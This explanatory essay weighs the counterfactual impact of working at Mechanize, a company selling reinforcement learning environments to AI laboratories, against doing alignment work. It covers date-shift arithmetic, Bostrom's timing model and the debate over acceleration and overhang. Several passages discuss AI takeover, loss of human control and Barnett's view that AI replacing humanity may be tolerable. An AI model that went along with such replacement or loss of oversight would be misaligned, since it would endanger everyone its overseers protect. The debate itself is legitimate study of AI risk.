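# Counterfactual impact when safety researchers choose between labour automation and alignment work

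## The choice and how to measure what it changes

Some people who study the risks of advanced AI do alignment work, technical research that aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Others have gone into labour automation, where they build AI systems that do whole jobs or tasks that paid workers do now. Comparing the two choices requires estimating the counterfactual impact of each, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they had not. Economists make the same comparison when they evaluate a training scheme or a tax credit. It is harder here because the effect is one person's small influence on a worldwide industry, and nobody can observe how that industry would have developed both with and without that person's work.

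### Mechanize

One much-discussed case is Mechanize, a company that Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced on April 17, 2025. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they promised virtual work environments, benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and training data that would make it possible to automate the entire economy. They sized the market by workers' current wages, which total about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Their backers were the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch.

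All three founders of Mechanize came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and its economic effects and that Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch by the time of the launch, while Besiroglu and Erdil meant to stay for another month or so. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. He could only be one if he had shared her fears, which is doubtful, since Patel wrote in his introduction to an interview with Erdil and Besiroglu that both think the whole "alignment" framing is wrong. Mechanize is therefore an imperfect example of worried people who speed up AI anyway. It is still useful because the founders had the knowledge to do either labour automation or alignment work, and because an engineer who does share Elmore's fears can apply for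 a job there.

Mechanize's home page describes a narrower business than its launch suggested. The company builds reinforcement learning environments and sells them to the companies that train the most capable AI models. It trains no models itself and plans no consumer products for the foreseeable future. In April 2025 Besiroglu said the immediate focus was white-collar work in general, because manual labour would need robots. The company then chose software engineering as its first target, while keeping the long-term aim of automating all valuable work.

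Mechanize remains small. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, an aggregator's page that lists Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot as the investors. Signalbase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round*, another aggregator's page, gives the same amount but lists Friedman and Collison, so the amount seems more certain than the investors' names. If the amount and the valuation are both right, the founders sold less than 2% of the company, which would be odd for a firm that needed investors' money to pay its staff. Estimates of its headcount range from about 20 in one of the company's job advertisements to 40 in Rocketlist's *Mechanize, Inc*.

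### How an environment changes a model

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task setting with automatic scoring, in which a model improves by trial and error. In its guide for job applicants, Mechanize compares a single task to an employer's take-home test. Each task has a prompt with instructions, a workspace with enough time and room for a complex solution, and a grader that turns the result into a number. If the task is to add a feature to an existing program, the grader might run tests to see whether the feature works. A second language model might then use a written rubric to check things that tests catch badly, such as whether the new code follows the existing code's conventions.

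The laboratory trains its model by running it on the task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. If two of eight attempts score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. One common family of training algorithms subtracts that average from each attempt's score, which gives the two successes +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failed ones less so. Over thousands of tasks, the model develops habits that raise the score, such as reading the existing code before changing it. If the tasks resemble the real job closely enough, some of the improvement carries over to work outside the environment. Most of an environment's value depends on how much carries over, which is an empirical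 question.

The same arithmetic explains why good tasks are hard to make. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the average and the algorithm gets no training signal. A useful task is therefore near the limit of what current models can do, and it becomes less useful as they improve. Mechanize wants every task to expose a real weakness in the best current models, and asks its engineers to show from many sampled attempts why the models fail. Often the grader is at fault. In one of the company's examples, a model was supposed to push its finished work to the main branch of a code repository. It made its own copy of the repository and pushed the work there, but the grader checked only the original and gave a score of zero. Training on that score would have discouraged work that may have been good. One engineer handles each task from idea to submission, which takes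 about a week, and checking the grader takes the largest share of that time.

NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes a coding agent that built a new environment for a visual counting task and then trained a small open model in it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. This is a vendor's own demonstration on one narrow skill, and the model was tested on the task it had practised, so it provides little evidence about whole jobs. It does show how much a supplier can influence a model without touching its parameters, because whoever writes the task and the grader decides which behaviour the laboratory's training will strengthen.

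### Why output is the wrong measure

An engineer who finishes a task a week will make about 45 in a year, but her impact is limited to the tasks the laboratories would not otherwise have had, and to what those tasks do to their models. If the next candidate on the list would have made 40, hiring her added five. If a rival company would also have sold the laboratories the equivalent of three of those five, she added two. These numbers are invented, but the correction generally runs in this direction. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person declined it, can make a person's impact much smaller than her output. The question of what would have happened otherwise comes up at three levels.

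**The worker.** The question at this level is whether somebody else would have done the job about as well. Applicants for the junior post need Python and up to two years' experience, and Mechanize's *Junior Software Engineer* advertisement states that they need no background in machine learning, so the pool of possible candidates is very large. Part of the work may not need a person for long, since Mechanize already automates some of its task creation, and in NVIDIA's example an agent wrote the whole environment. Strong engineers may be harder to replace. Mechanize's *Software Engineer* advertisement offers a base salary of $350,000, with bonuses that can exceed it for the best performers, and a company has little reason to pay that much unless it believes that strong engineers produce a good deal more than the people it could otherwise hire. This level hardly matters for a founder, because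 Mechanize and its vacancies would not exist without its three founders.

If Mechanize did not exist, the laboratories might have bought similar environments elsewhere, since by late 2026 they could choose among many sellers. Deeptune had raised $43 million to build what it calls training gyms, according to a March report (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune's $43M Series A*). In October Plato raised $16 million for simulated workplaces from backers including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Fleet sells copies of common office applications for models to practise on. Its annualized revenue grew from $1 million late one year to more than $60 million the next, a person with knowledge of its fundraising told The Information. Scale, a large data company, also licenses ready-made environments, including some for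 coding (*Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*).

This is decent evidence that one supplier more or less matters little now, but weaker evidence that it mattered little in April 2025, when the founders made their choice. Some later firms may have entered the market because early ones showed that laboratories would pay, in which case the early firms deserve some of the credit or blame for all of it. A rival's environment would also be only a partial substitute if Mechanize is right that its careful grading sets its tasks apart from public benchmarks scraped from open-source code.

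If nobody sold environments, laboratories could still build their own or reach the same abilities by another route, perhaps more slowly. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that full automation will come whatever any one group decides, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. But they also accept that people can delay a technology they cannot prevent. If so, a person's choice can change when automation arrives.

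### Shift in date

Effects on the pace of AI are best stated as a shift in date, meaning how many days, weeks or months earlier a given level of AI arrives because of an action. If the technology is coming in any case, no single engineer causes it, so asking whether someone caused it doesn't help anyone choose between jobs. It is more useful to ask how much sooner the technology arrives because of an engineer's work, since the answer can differ from one engineer to the next. Measuring in time also makes it possible to add up effects that occur through separate routes, such as revenue and faster research.

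One person's effect on the date of full automation will be tiny, but not necessarily negligible. By the founders' figure, the world's wages total about $164 billion a day, or $114 million a minute, so shifting the date by one minute affects a sum more than 300 times the engineer's base salary. These figures indicate only the scale, because wages are a poor measure of the gain from automation when a worker may lose what an employer saves.

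How far a researcher's work shifts the date of automation depends on which milestone is being dated. Around the time of the launch, Erdil told Patel that he expected AI able to do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu put it perhaps five years sooner. Besiroglu thought that several large abilities were still missing and that each might need much more computing power, which would become ever harder to supply. If he is roughly right, an excellent coding environment could bring competent AI programmers forward by weeks but full remote automation by almost nothing, because the later milestone would still have to wait for chips and power stations. Someone who expects AI programmers to speed up everything after them would conclude that the same environment could bring full remote automation significantly closer.

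To get from a job offer to a judgement, one has to estimate a chain of quantities:

1. The added work: how much more or better work gets done because this person, and not the next candidate, holds the post.
2. The product: how much more capable the laboratories' models become as a result, after subtracting what other suppliers would have provided.
3. Money and research speed. More useful models bring in revenue and investor confidence, which pay for more AI development; this loop is the investment feedback. Models can also do part of the work of building better models, which is the research feedback. Mechanize's turn to software engineering makes the second loop hard to ignore, since laboratories employ a great many software engineers.
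4. The date: how much earlier the milestone arrives once both loops have run.
5. The value of having it earlier, by a day or a minute.

For shifts as small as one person can cause, the last step is to calculate the impact through pace as Δt × v, where Δt is the shift in days, positive when AI comes sooner, and v is the value to everybody of each day gained. The sign of v is disputed, so two people can agree that an engineer brings advanced AI forward by a minute and disagree about whether she did good or harm. The estimate of Δt is also fragile. If each of the first four links is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 81.

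We can't infer v from market prices alone, because so much of it consists of externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside the transaction. Mechanize and a laboratory agree on a price that suits them both. They don't negotiate with the bookkeeper who loses her job, the patient who gets a new drug sooner, or the people who would suffer if a badly aligned system got out of control. A high salary is evidence that a job matters to the buyer, but not of how the job affects everyone else.

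Alignment work needs the same test. A count of a researcher's papers is as poor a measure of her impact as a count of tasks is of the engineer's. If she turns down a post at a laboratory, another applicant will take it, and if the laboratory needs a result to ship a product, its staff may well find it without her. Some alignment methods also make models more useful to customers, and so contribute to the same chain of effects. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But the larger aim of alignment work is usually to improve the odds that advanced AI goes well, whenever it comes. That effect isn't measured in days, so comparing the two jobs requires a judgement about how many days of delay would be worth as much as a given reduction in risk. Because somebody else will take whichever job a person declines,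 the effect of the choice is the difference between the two jobs' counterfactual impacts, not between their total outputs.

There are three main views on this choice. Mechanize's founders and their supporters argue that automation will bring so much wealth and medical progress that capable people should help it arrive sooner. Their critics argue that any speedup leaves less time to make advanced AI safe, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should refuse to contribute. Others observe that laboratories will spend heavily on automation with or without one more engineer, and conclude that an engineer would change the most by doing valuable work the laboratories would otherwise leave undone.

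## The case for speeding up automation

Mechanize's founders expect the gains from automation to be enormous. In his April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil predicted that an automated economy will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of 1800, and that the gains will include medical products nobody can yet imagine. He thinks wages will probably rise at first, because AI will take over parts of people's jobs and make the rest of their work more valuable, and then fall as AI competes for whole jobs. By then, he thinks, people will own enormous amounts of capital, and even those who own none will live much better than they do now. He didn't say how the wealth would reach somebody with neither a wage nor capital, which is the least supported step in his account.

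In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) also bases his case on faster medical progress and prosperity for billions of living people. Replying to a reader who preferred specialised tools such as AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, he explained why he would automate ordinary work as well. He pointed out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also required an industry that could liquefy helium at scale. Curing cancer or reversing ageing will likewise take factories and supply chains, so he expects general-purpose digital workers to do more for health than better medical AI alone. He conceded that the usefulness of such workers also makes them risky.

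### The cost of a year's delay

If automation would save lives, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Erdil told Patel that a one-year delay might mean the deaths of 100 million people alive today, and maybe 150 or 200 million. He multiplied the lowest figure by $10 million, a high estimate of what preventing one death is worth in a rich country. The result is $1,000 trillion, about 17 times the world's yearly wages.

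Both of Erdil's inputs look too high. The United Nations counts about 60 million deaths a year, so his lowest figure is two-thirds above the present toll, although that number will rise as the world's population ages. Most people also die in countries where nobody could pay close to $10 million to prevent a death.

Besiroglu estimated, without putting a dollar value on lives, that consumers might give up tens of trillions of dollars of consumption to have automation a year earlier. He based this on simple models of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. He gave no details, but a standard model produces a figure of about that size. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and automation multiplies consumption by ten. Bringing automation forward by a year gives people one more year at ten times their old consumption. Under the logarithmic assumption,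 that gain equals the loss from living for a year on a tenth of their old consumption, so they would give up 90% of a year's consumption to get it. That is $54 trillion if we use the world's $60 trillion of wages as a rough stand-in for consumption.

AI would not prevent all 60 million annual deaths, and it would not start preventing them at once. Charlie Guthmann, in a reply to Barnett, estimated that even if sufficiently capable AI existed in 2030, it would have little effect on the drugs people take before the early 2040s, since approval alone takes at least seven years. But such a lag matters less than it seems to. Suppose AI eventually cuts annual deaths from 60 million to 20 million, in equal steps over twenty years. Delaying AI by a year then adds 2 million deaths in each of those twenty years, or 40 million in total, the same as if the whole drop had happened overnight. The total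 is 40 million rather than 60 million because AI never prevents the remaining 20 million deaths a year. Delay would also cause fewer deaths if regulators and hospitals were the real limit, because earlier AI would then only mean a longer wait for them.

We have to weigh these deaths against any reduction in risk from the delay. If a year's delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by Δp, it saves Δp × 8.2 billion living people in expectation but leads to about 60 million deaths. The lives saved equal the lives lost when Δp is 60/8,200, or about 0.7 percentage points. Using Erdil's lowest figure of 100 million deaths, the break-even is 1.2 points, and using his highest, it is 2.4.

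Barnett's examples lie far to either side of this line. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. The first delay would reduce the risk by about 14 times the break-even amount per year, and the second by about a seventh of it. Many of his critics could agree with him on both cases if they counted only living people. They disagree with him about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Barnett thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. If only living people count, anyone who puts the total risk below 0.7% has to reject even a one-year delay, because even removing all of the risk would not justify the wait. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about a twenty-seventh of that risk.

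The break-even figure also weights every death equally. That is fair if automation leads to treatments that keep everybody young for centuries, because someone who dies the year before the treatments arrive loses as much as anyone else. If automation only improves ordinary medicine, the people who die during the delay, most of them old, might lose ten years each, while an average person killed in a catastrophe would lose about 40. The break-even then falls to about 0.2 points.

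The same arithmetic applies to the much smaller shifts that one engineer could cause. Sixty million deaths a year is about 115 a minute. If we count only people alive today and assume AI could prevent all those deaths, bringing automation forward by one minute would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance that everyone dies by more than about one in 70 million.

The date of automation hardly affects these figures, since most of the people who will die in the 2040s are alive today, but it affects how much time alignment researchers have left, and so how much an extra year might be worth to them. In a podcast with Barnett recorded before Mechanize's launch, Erdil thought AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, later than the 2045 he gave Patel. In November 2023 he had said 40 years, and the laboratories' revenue had since grown faster than he expected. Barnett expected the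 capabilities needed for very rapid growth in 10 to 15 years.

Those forecasts are now about a year and a half old. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters that includes Besiroglu and Erdil, and reports that everyone in the group who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Erdil and Besiroglu may therefore no longer hold the 2040s forecasts they held when they started the company.

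### Whether more time makes AI safer

Patel asked the founders why speed should matter if going faster lowers the odds that the transition succeeds. Besiroglu answered that the trade-off may not exist. Erdil supported this by arguing that alignment research depends on large models. He said that if researchers had worked on alignment with the computing budgets of 2016, they would have got basically nowhere and found none of the things that have since proved useful. He expects that a pause today would leave them in a similar position in ten years.

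This argument has some merit, since researchers can't study how a capable language model responds to training until somebody has built one. But the comparison with 2016 makes a pause starting now look worse than it should. Models at that time could not hold a conversation or work through a long programming task, whereas today's models give researchers plenty of behaviour to study and many open questions about it.

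Researchers also don't necessarily benefit when models improve faster. If they need access to new models, it helps them to keep pace with those models, which they can do however fast models improve. Suppose they need a year with each generation to find its main faults. If laboratories release a new generation every eight months, researchers lose a third of that year. If a generation lasts eighteen months, they finish and then learn little for six months. Erdil's argument counts against delay only in the second case, where researchers have run out of useful things to learn from the models they have.

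Patel asked Erdil whether speed improves the prospects for alignment, or whether it makes no difference to safety and we might as well have the cancer cures a year sooner. Erdil chose the second. The founders' case at this point therefore depends on speed having almost no effect on risk, which is a stronger claim than being unsure whether speed raises or lowers it. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points and a 40% chance that it would raise it by five. She is very unsure of the direction, but she still expects the delay to reduce the risk by one point, which is enough to justify it on the UN's count of deaths.

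Barnett also argues that planes, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. He thinks AI is following the same course, since models have become better at doing what users want and keeping to their safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that this good behaviour is a pretence. He based this view on the models available in January 2026, and his critics dispute, among other things, how far it applies to much more capable ones.

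The history Barnett cites supports using a technology to learn about it, but not necessarily improving it as fast as possible. A commenter, titotal, agreed with Barnett that people learn to adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very quick. Engineers who have worked on one type of aircraft for ten years know more about its faults than engineers who switch to a new type every year. Learning through use also requires people to survive each failure and correct it, which they could not do if the failure were extinction.

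### Effects on the far future

The break-even leaves out people not yet born. Patel objected that the harm from a year's delay, however large, is small compared with even a slight change in the odds that the whole future goes well. The best-known version of this argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated that a civilisation spread through space could support far more than 10²³ human lives. If all those lives count, a tiny reduction in extinction risk does more good than saving billions of people through faster technology. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh most in our decisions, often relies on this kind of reasoning.

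The founders doubt that anyone can predict such effects well enough to act on them. Besiroglu, borrowing a question from the economist Robin Hanson, asked what somebody in the 1500s could have done, knowing only what people knew then, to improve today's world. He thinks we are in a worse position than that person, because he expects far more change between now and the end of technological progress than there has been since the 1500s. Patel gave the British campaign against slavery as an example of people changing the future for the better. Erdil answered that industrialisation had made forced labour inefficient, and that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without pressure from Britain.

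Patel then argued that AI is different because a person only has to influence one crucial period that is coming soon, rather than some emperor a thousand years from now. Erdil accepted that people have more influence now than at other times, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but still considered it small. Besiroglu said this was because he expects a great many firms to carry out the transition and economic forces to decide most of what they do, so the preferences of any one laboratory will matter little. He granted that a person could have much more influence if a few laboratories dominated. That is more likely if AI can rapidly speed up AI research, which both founders doubt.

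This answer applies to the founders as well as their opponents, because if economic forces determine what thousands of firms do, a single start-up can't do much to change when automation arrives. A widely spread transition reduces the impact of both the engineer at Mechanize and the alignment researcher, and it favours the engineer's job only if it reduces the researcher's impact by more. The difficulty of prediction also doesn't count against all alignment work. Erdil suggested to Patel that people could train present AI systems to value happiness and dislike suffering, since near-term effects are easier to foresee.

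Besides raising the problem of prediction, Barnett replies to longtermism that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably carry on, build their own civilisation and perhaps colonise space, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave a lifeless planet. He calls the AI case a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for eight billion people, but other minds would still have the future that Bostrom worried about losing. Barnett argues that anyone who claims astronomical benefits for a delay would have to show that it permanently improves the far future and doesn't just postpone the handover to AI.

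David Denkenberger objected that this holds only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as a future run by people. Barnett responded that people will probably lose control at some point anyway, so preventing a takeover would gain them only a very short period by astronomical standards. Denkenberger then pointed out that a 99% chance of eventually losing control still leaves a 1% chance of keeping it. One per cent of 10²³ lives is 10²¹, more than 100 billion times the number of people alive today. To reject this argument, Barnett must either be practically certain that humans will lose control or refuse to multiply small chances by enormous stakes. His comparisons with housing policy and war, where hardly anybody reasons this way, suggest that he would refuse. Toby Tremlett separately objected that somebody might misuse AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems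 can keep themselves running. If that weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and no AI would be left running to replace humanity.

### Bostrom's timing model

Twenty-three years after his *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) sets the far future aside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people should launch AI far more capable than themselves if only the interests of those already alive count, and compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

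Bostrom's simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

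The 97% figure also shows how much the model leaves out. Bostrom notes that x can equally stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

A more realistic version allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a price, because people go on dying at the annual rate m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40. After a successful launch the rate is m₁, or 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year. If r is the continuous rate of that decline, the wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is

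t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waits, in years:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long waits make sense mainly when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting usually achieves little, and if it is very fast, further waiting soon becomes unnecessary. Bostrom then adds complications that change the best launch dates but not this pattern. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with the years they already have, should wait longer. The launch should come sooner if life after it would be much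 better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor also favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

The simplifying assumption that 1 in 40 people die each year makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. That rate would mean 205 million deaths a year worldwide, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population. Most people die late in life, so fewer would die during a short wait than a constant rate of 2.5% implies. If the rate is 0.76% instead, the best wait for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year goes from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less if we allow for today's population growing older in the meantime. At that rate of safety progress, the starting risk below which an immediate launch is best drops from 19%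 to 6%.

Bostrom bases his practical conclusion on dividing the time before launch into two periods. In the first, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people in all areas, so safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely, so researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety then improves very rapidly for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, at roughly its earlier pace for several years, and extremely slowly after that.

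People keep dying both before AGI is available and during any pause afterwards, so it makes sense to wait when each month removes the most risk, which is soon after AGI becomes available. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years. Where the planner can also shorten the period before AGI, it is often worth doing so. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI would take five years by default, but the best launch date is only 1.3 years from the start.

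In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. The paper does support Mechanize's founders. It shows that someone who takes a 20% risk of extinction seriously, but counts only living people, could still want AGI sooner. It also offers a reason for speed that Erdil didn't give Patel, which is that researchers may learn more about safety in a few months with the finished system than in years without it.

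In a headnote to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and warns that other important factors bear on which date would be best. Some readers objected to the choice of whose interests count. Jan Kulveit, one of them, argued that counting life-years ignores living people's wishes for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people, though it might form part of a better one.

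Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause, and labour automation helps only with the first. He thinks a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equally small change in the date when AGI becomes possible. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, and he notes that leads are currently a few months. A supplier that sells training environments to several competing laboratories may help all of them reach AGI sooner, but it doesn't give any of them a longer lead to use for a pause.

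## The case against adding speed

People who think advanced AI might kill everyone have a direct reason not to bring it forward, because preparing for it takes time. More staff can't always make up for lost months. Researchers who want to see how a model's behaviour changes over half a year of use need half a year, whether there are ten of them or a hundred. Legislators have to notice a problem, draft a law, debate it and set up an agency to enforce it, and better coding models do little to speed this up. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that building a strong AI safety community in China will probably take a long time, and that putting off all work of this kind has drawbacks.

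If losing a year of preparation does more harm than good, so does the very small speedup that one engineer adds, in proportion to its size. Even someone who counts only people alive today should therefore oppose any speedup, however small, if she thinks an extra year would lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, the break-even point.

Counting future generations makes the case against speed much stronger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Barnett that reaching advanced AI a year sooner adds only about one part in ten billion to the resources a civilisation could eventually use in space. On that view, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it improves the odds of a good future by more than one in ten billion. Greenblatt thought the indirect effects of delay could go either way, though delay looked better to him at present. He said the answer was unclear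 if only people alive today count.

A new company can also make its rivals hurry. One forum commenter argued in 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic had released better models than anyone else, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have sold ChatGPT for longer before needing something better. Each new feature forced the other company to respond. Mechanize doesn't compete with the laboratories, but it could have a similar effect if one of them buys better coding tasks from it, pulls ahead and pushes the others to spend more. This effect is probably weaker than in the commenter's example, because several laboratories now compete hard and can choose among many suppliers.

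### Whether a small speedup grows

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, sets out the case against helping to speed up AI at all. It addresses readers who see more than a 10% chance that badly aligned AI leads to catastrophe. It responded to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and thought others would have developed something like it anyway. Conjecture replied that few people worked at the frontier before ChatGPT and that they could overlook good ideas for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A small circle around the text game AI Dungeon used the technique for a few years before it became widely known and laboratories began training models to do it.

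Conjecture also argued that small speedups grow. Its graph shows AI capability rising exponentially towards a lethal level, with a second curve that starts slightly higher and reaches that level much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected in the forum discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the "small" increase in the graph shortened the remaining time by between a third and a half, which only a very large breakthrough could do.

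The mathematics supports Shah. If capability doubles every year and a discovery immediately raises it by 10%, the rest of the field would have needed log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, to make the same gain. Every later milestone then comes 50 days sooner, whether it was two years away or twenty. The difference in capability with and without the discovery grows over time, but the shift in date stays the same. Conjecture replied that $2 billion of extra investment growing at 20% a year becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. It becomes about $12.4 billion, but if all investment in AI grows at 20%, the extra money remains the same share of the total.

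Conjecture could still be right if AI progress speeds up further progress more strongly. Another commenter suggested a hyperbolic model, in which the growth rate rises with capability. The simplest version is dC/dt = kC², where C is capability and k is a constant. Capability then becomes infinite after 1/(kC) years, so raising C by 10% divides the remaining time by 1.1. This brings the date forward by about 11 months if ten years remained, and by about 33 days if one year remained. Early work therefore brings the date forward more than late work in this model, and the dispute depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

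### Overhang

A speedup can also shrink over time. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that allows faster progress later if progress is slower now. Suppose laboratories stop training larger models for three years while the computing power available to them doubles every year. When they start again, they can immediately use eight times as much. Without the pause, they would have had about a year to study the models at each of the three doublings. If computing power were the only limit, the pause would not delay the most dangerous models, and researchers would lose the chance to study the ones in between.

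The same reasoning can justify faster progress now. If researchers find an easy improvement today, nobody can find it later, so progress slows when it would otherwise have been quickest. For early progress to be repaid in this way, several things have to be true:

- Somebody would have made the improvement anyway before AI became dangerous.
- Later progress depends on something that the early work doesn't speed up, such as the construction of chip factories.
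- Better models don't attract enough money and talent to remove that limit.
- The improvement isn't the last thing needed for dangerous AI.

A commenter on Conjecture's post described two extreme cases of speeding up AI research. In one, a button instantly completes half of the research remaining before advanced AI, then stops progress for exactly the time it saved. Advanced AI arrives on the same date, and safety researchers get years with better models to study. In the other, current models are one easy improvement away from advanced AI, so whoever makes that improvement brings about the advanced AI that everyone was still preparing for.

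The condition about money and talent looks weakest. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that safety researchers used overhangs to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and wider public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. The essay calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Chip supply was the best remaining candidate, but the essay notes that five technology companies now spend more on capital equipment than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. When better models lead to spending on that scale, they help to remove the limit on chips that was supposed to slow progress.

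Weak evidence from other technologies also counts against the idea that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technological progress, reported that large advances did not seem to change the rate of progress afterwards. If early gains used up later ones, progress should have slowed. The researcher called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also still growing exponentially, so they may be poor evidence about a technology near its limits.

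### The value of time now and later

Christiano accepted that early acceleration brings advanced AI forward. In his reply to Conjecture, he guessed that making AI seem a year more advanced now would bring it forward by only half a year, because building products, training staff and expanding computing power also take time. He also thought that a year close to the arrival of dangerous systems is worth much more than a year well before it, since researchers then have better models to study and governments and companies take the risk more seriously.

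In his example, dangerous AI is ten years away, with five years of weak models followed by five years of strong ones. A burst of early progress brings the strong models a year sooner and the dangerous ones half a year sooner, which leaves researchers four years with weak models and five and a half with strong ones. If a year with strong models is worth twice as much as a year with weak ones, the original schedule is worth 5 + (5 × 2) = 15 units and the faster one is worth 4 + (5.5 × 2) = 15. The totals are equal because the extra half-year with strong models makes up for the lost year with weak ones.

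If acceleration loses a year now and a fraction f of a year is regained later, later time must be worth at least 1/f times as much as present time for acceleration to be worthwhile. If only a quarter of a year is regained, later time must be worth four times as much. Christiano thought most early safety work was worth less than a tenth of work done close to the danger, though he allowed that the average difference could be smaller. At a ratio of ten, regaining about five weeks would be enough. He nevertheless judged in 2023 that faster progress had probably become harmful. He put the turning point around GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, while Conjecture put it around GPT-2, released a year earlier. He added that he might turn out to be wrong if useful safety work needed the later models.

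Christiano's premise becomes an argument against speed as dangerous systems get closer. For someone who expects them within a few years, the valuable period has already begun, so a year lost now is worth about as much as a year regained later, and nearly all the lost time has to be regained. Someone who shares the 2025 forecast by Mechanize's founders of about 2045 can still consider the present early. The founders also expected computing power to hold back full automation, and lost time can be regained only if there is a limit of that kind. The overhang argument therefore supports Mechanize most under its founders' forecasts and very little under those of the people most worried about AI.

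### A model of pausing and early investment

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shows how slowing one kind of progress could make a later period of explosive progress faster. In the model, capability depends on investment, the computing power each dollar buys, and the capability software gets from each unit of computing power. Each of these has unused potential. The explosive period begins once capability reaches a fixed level, roughly when AI can do more than 90% of intellectual work. Because that level is fixed, using more of one factor's potential beforehand leaves more of the others' unused.

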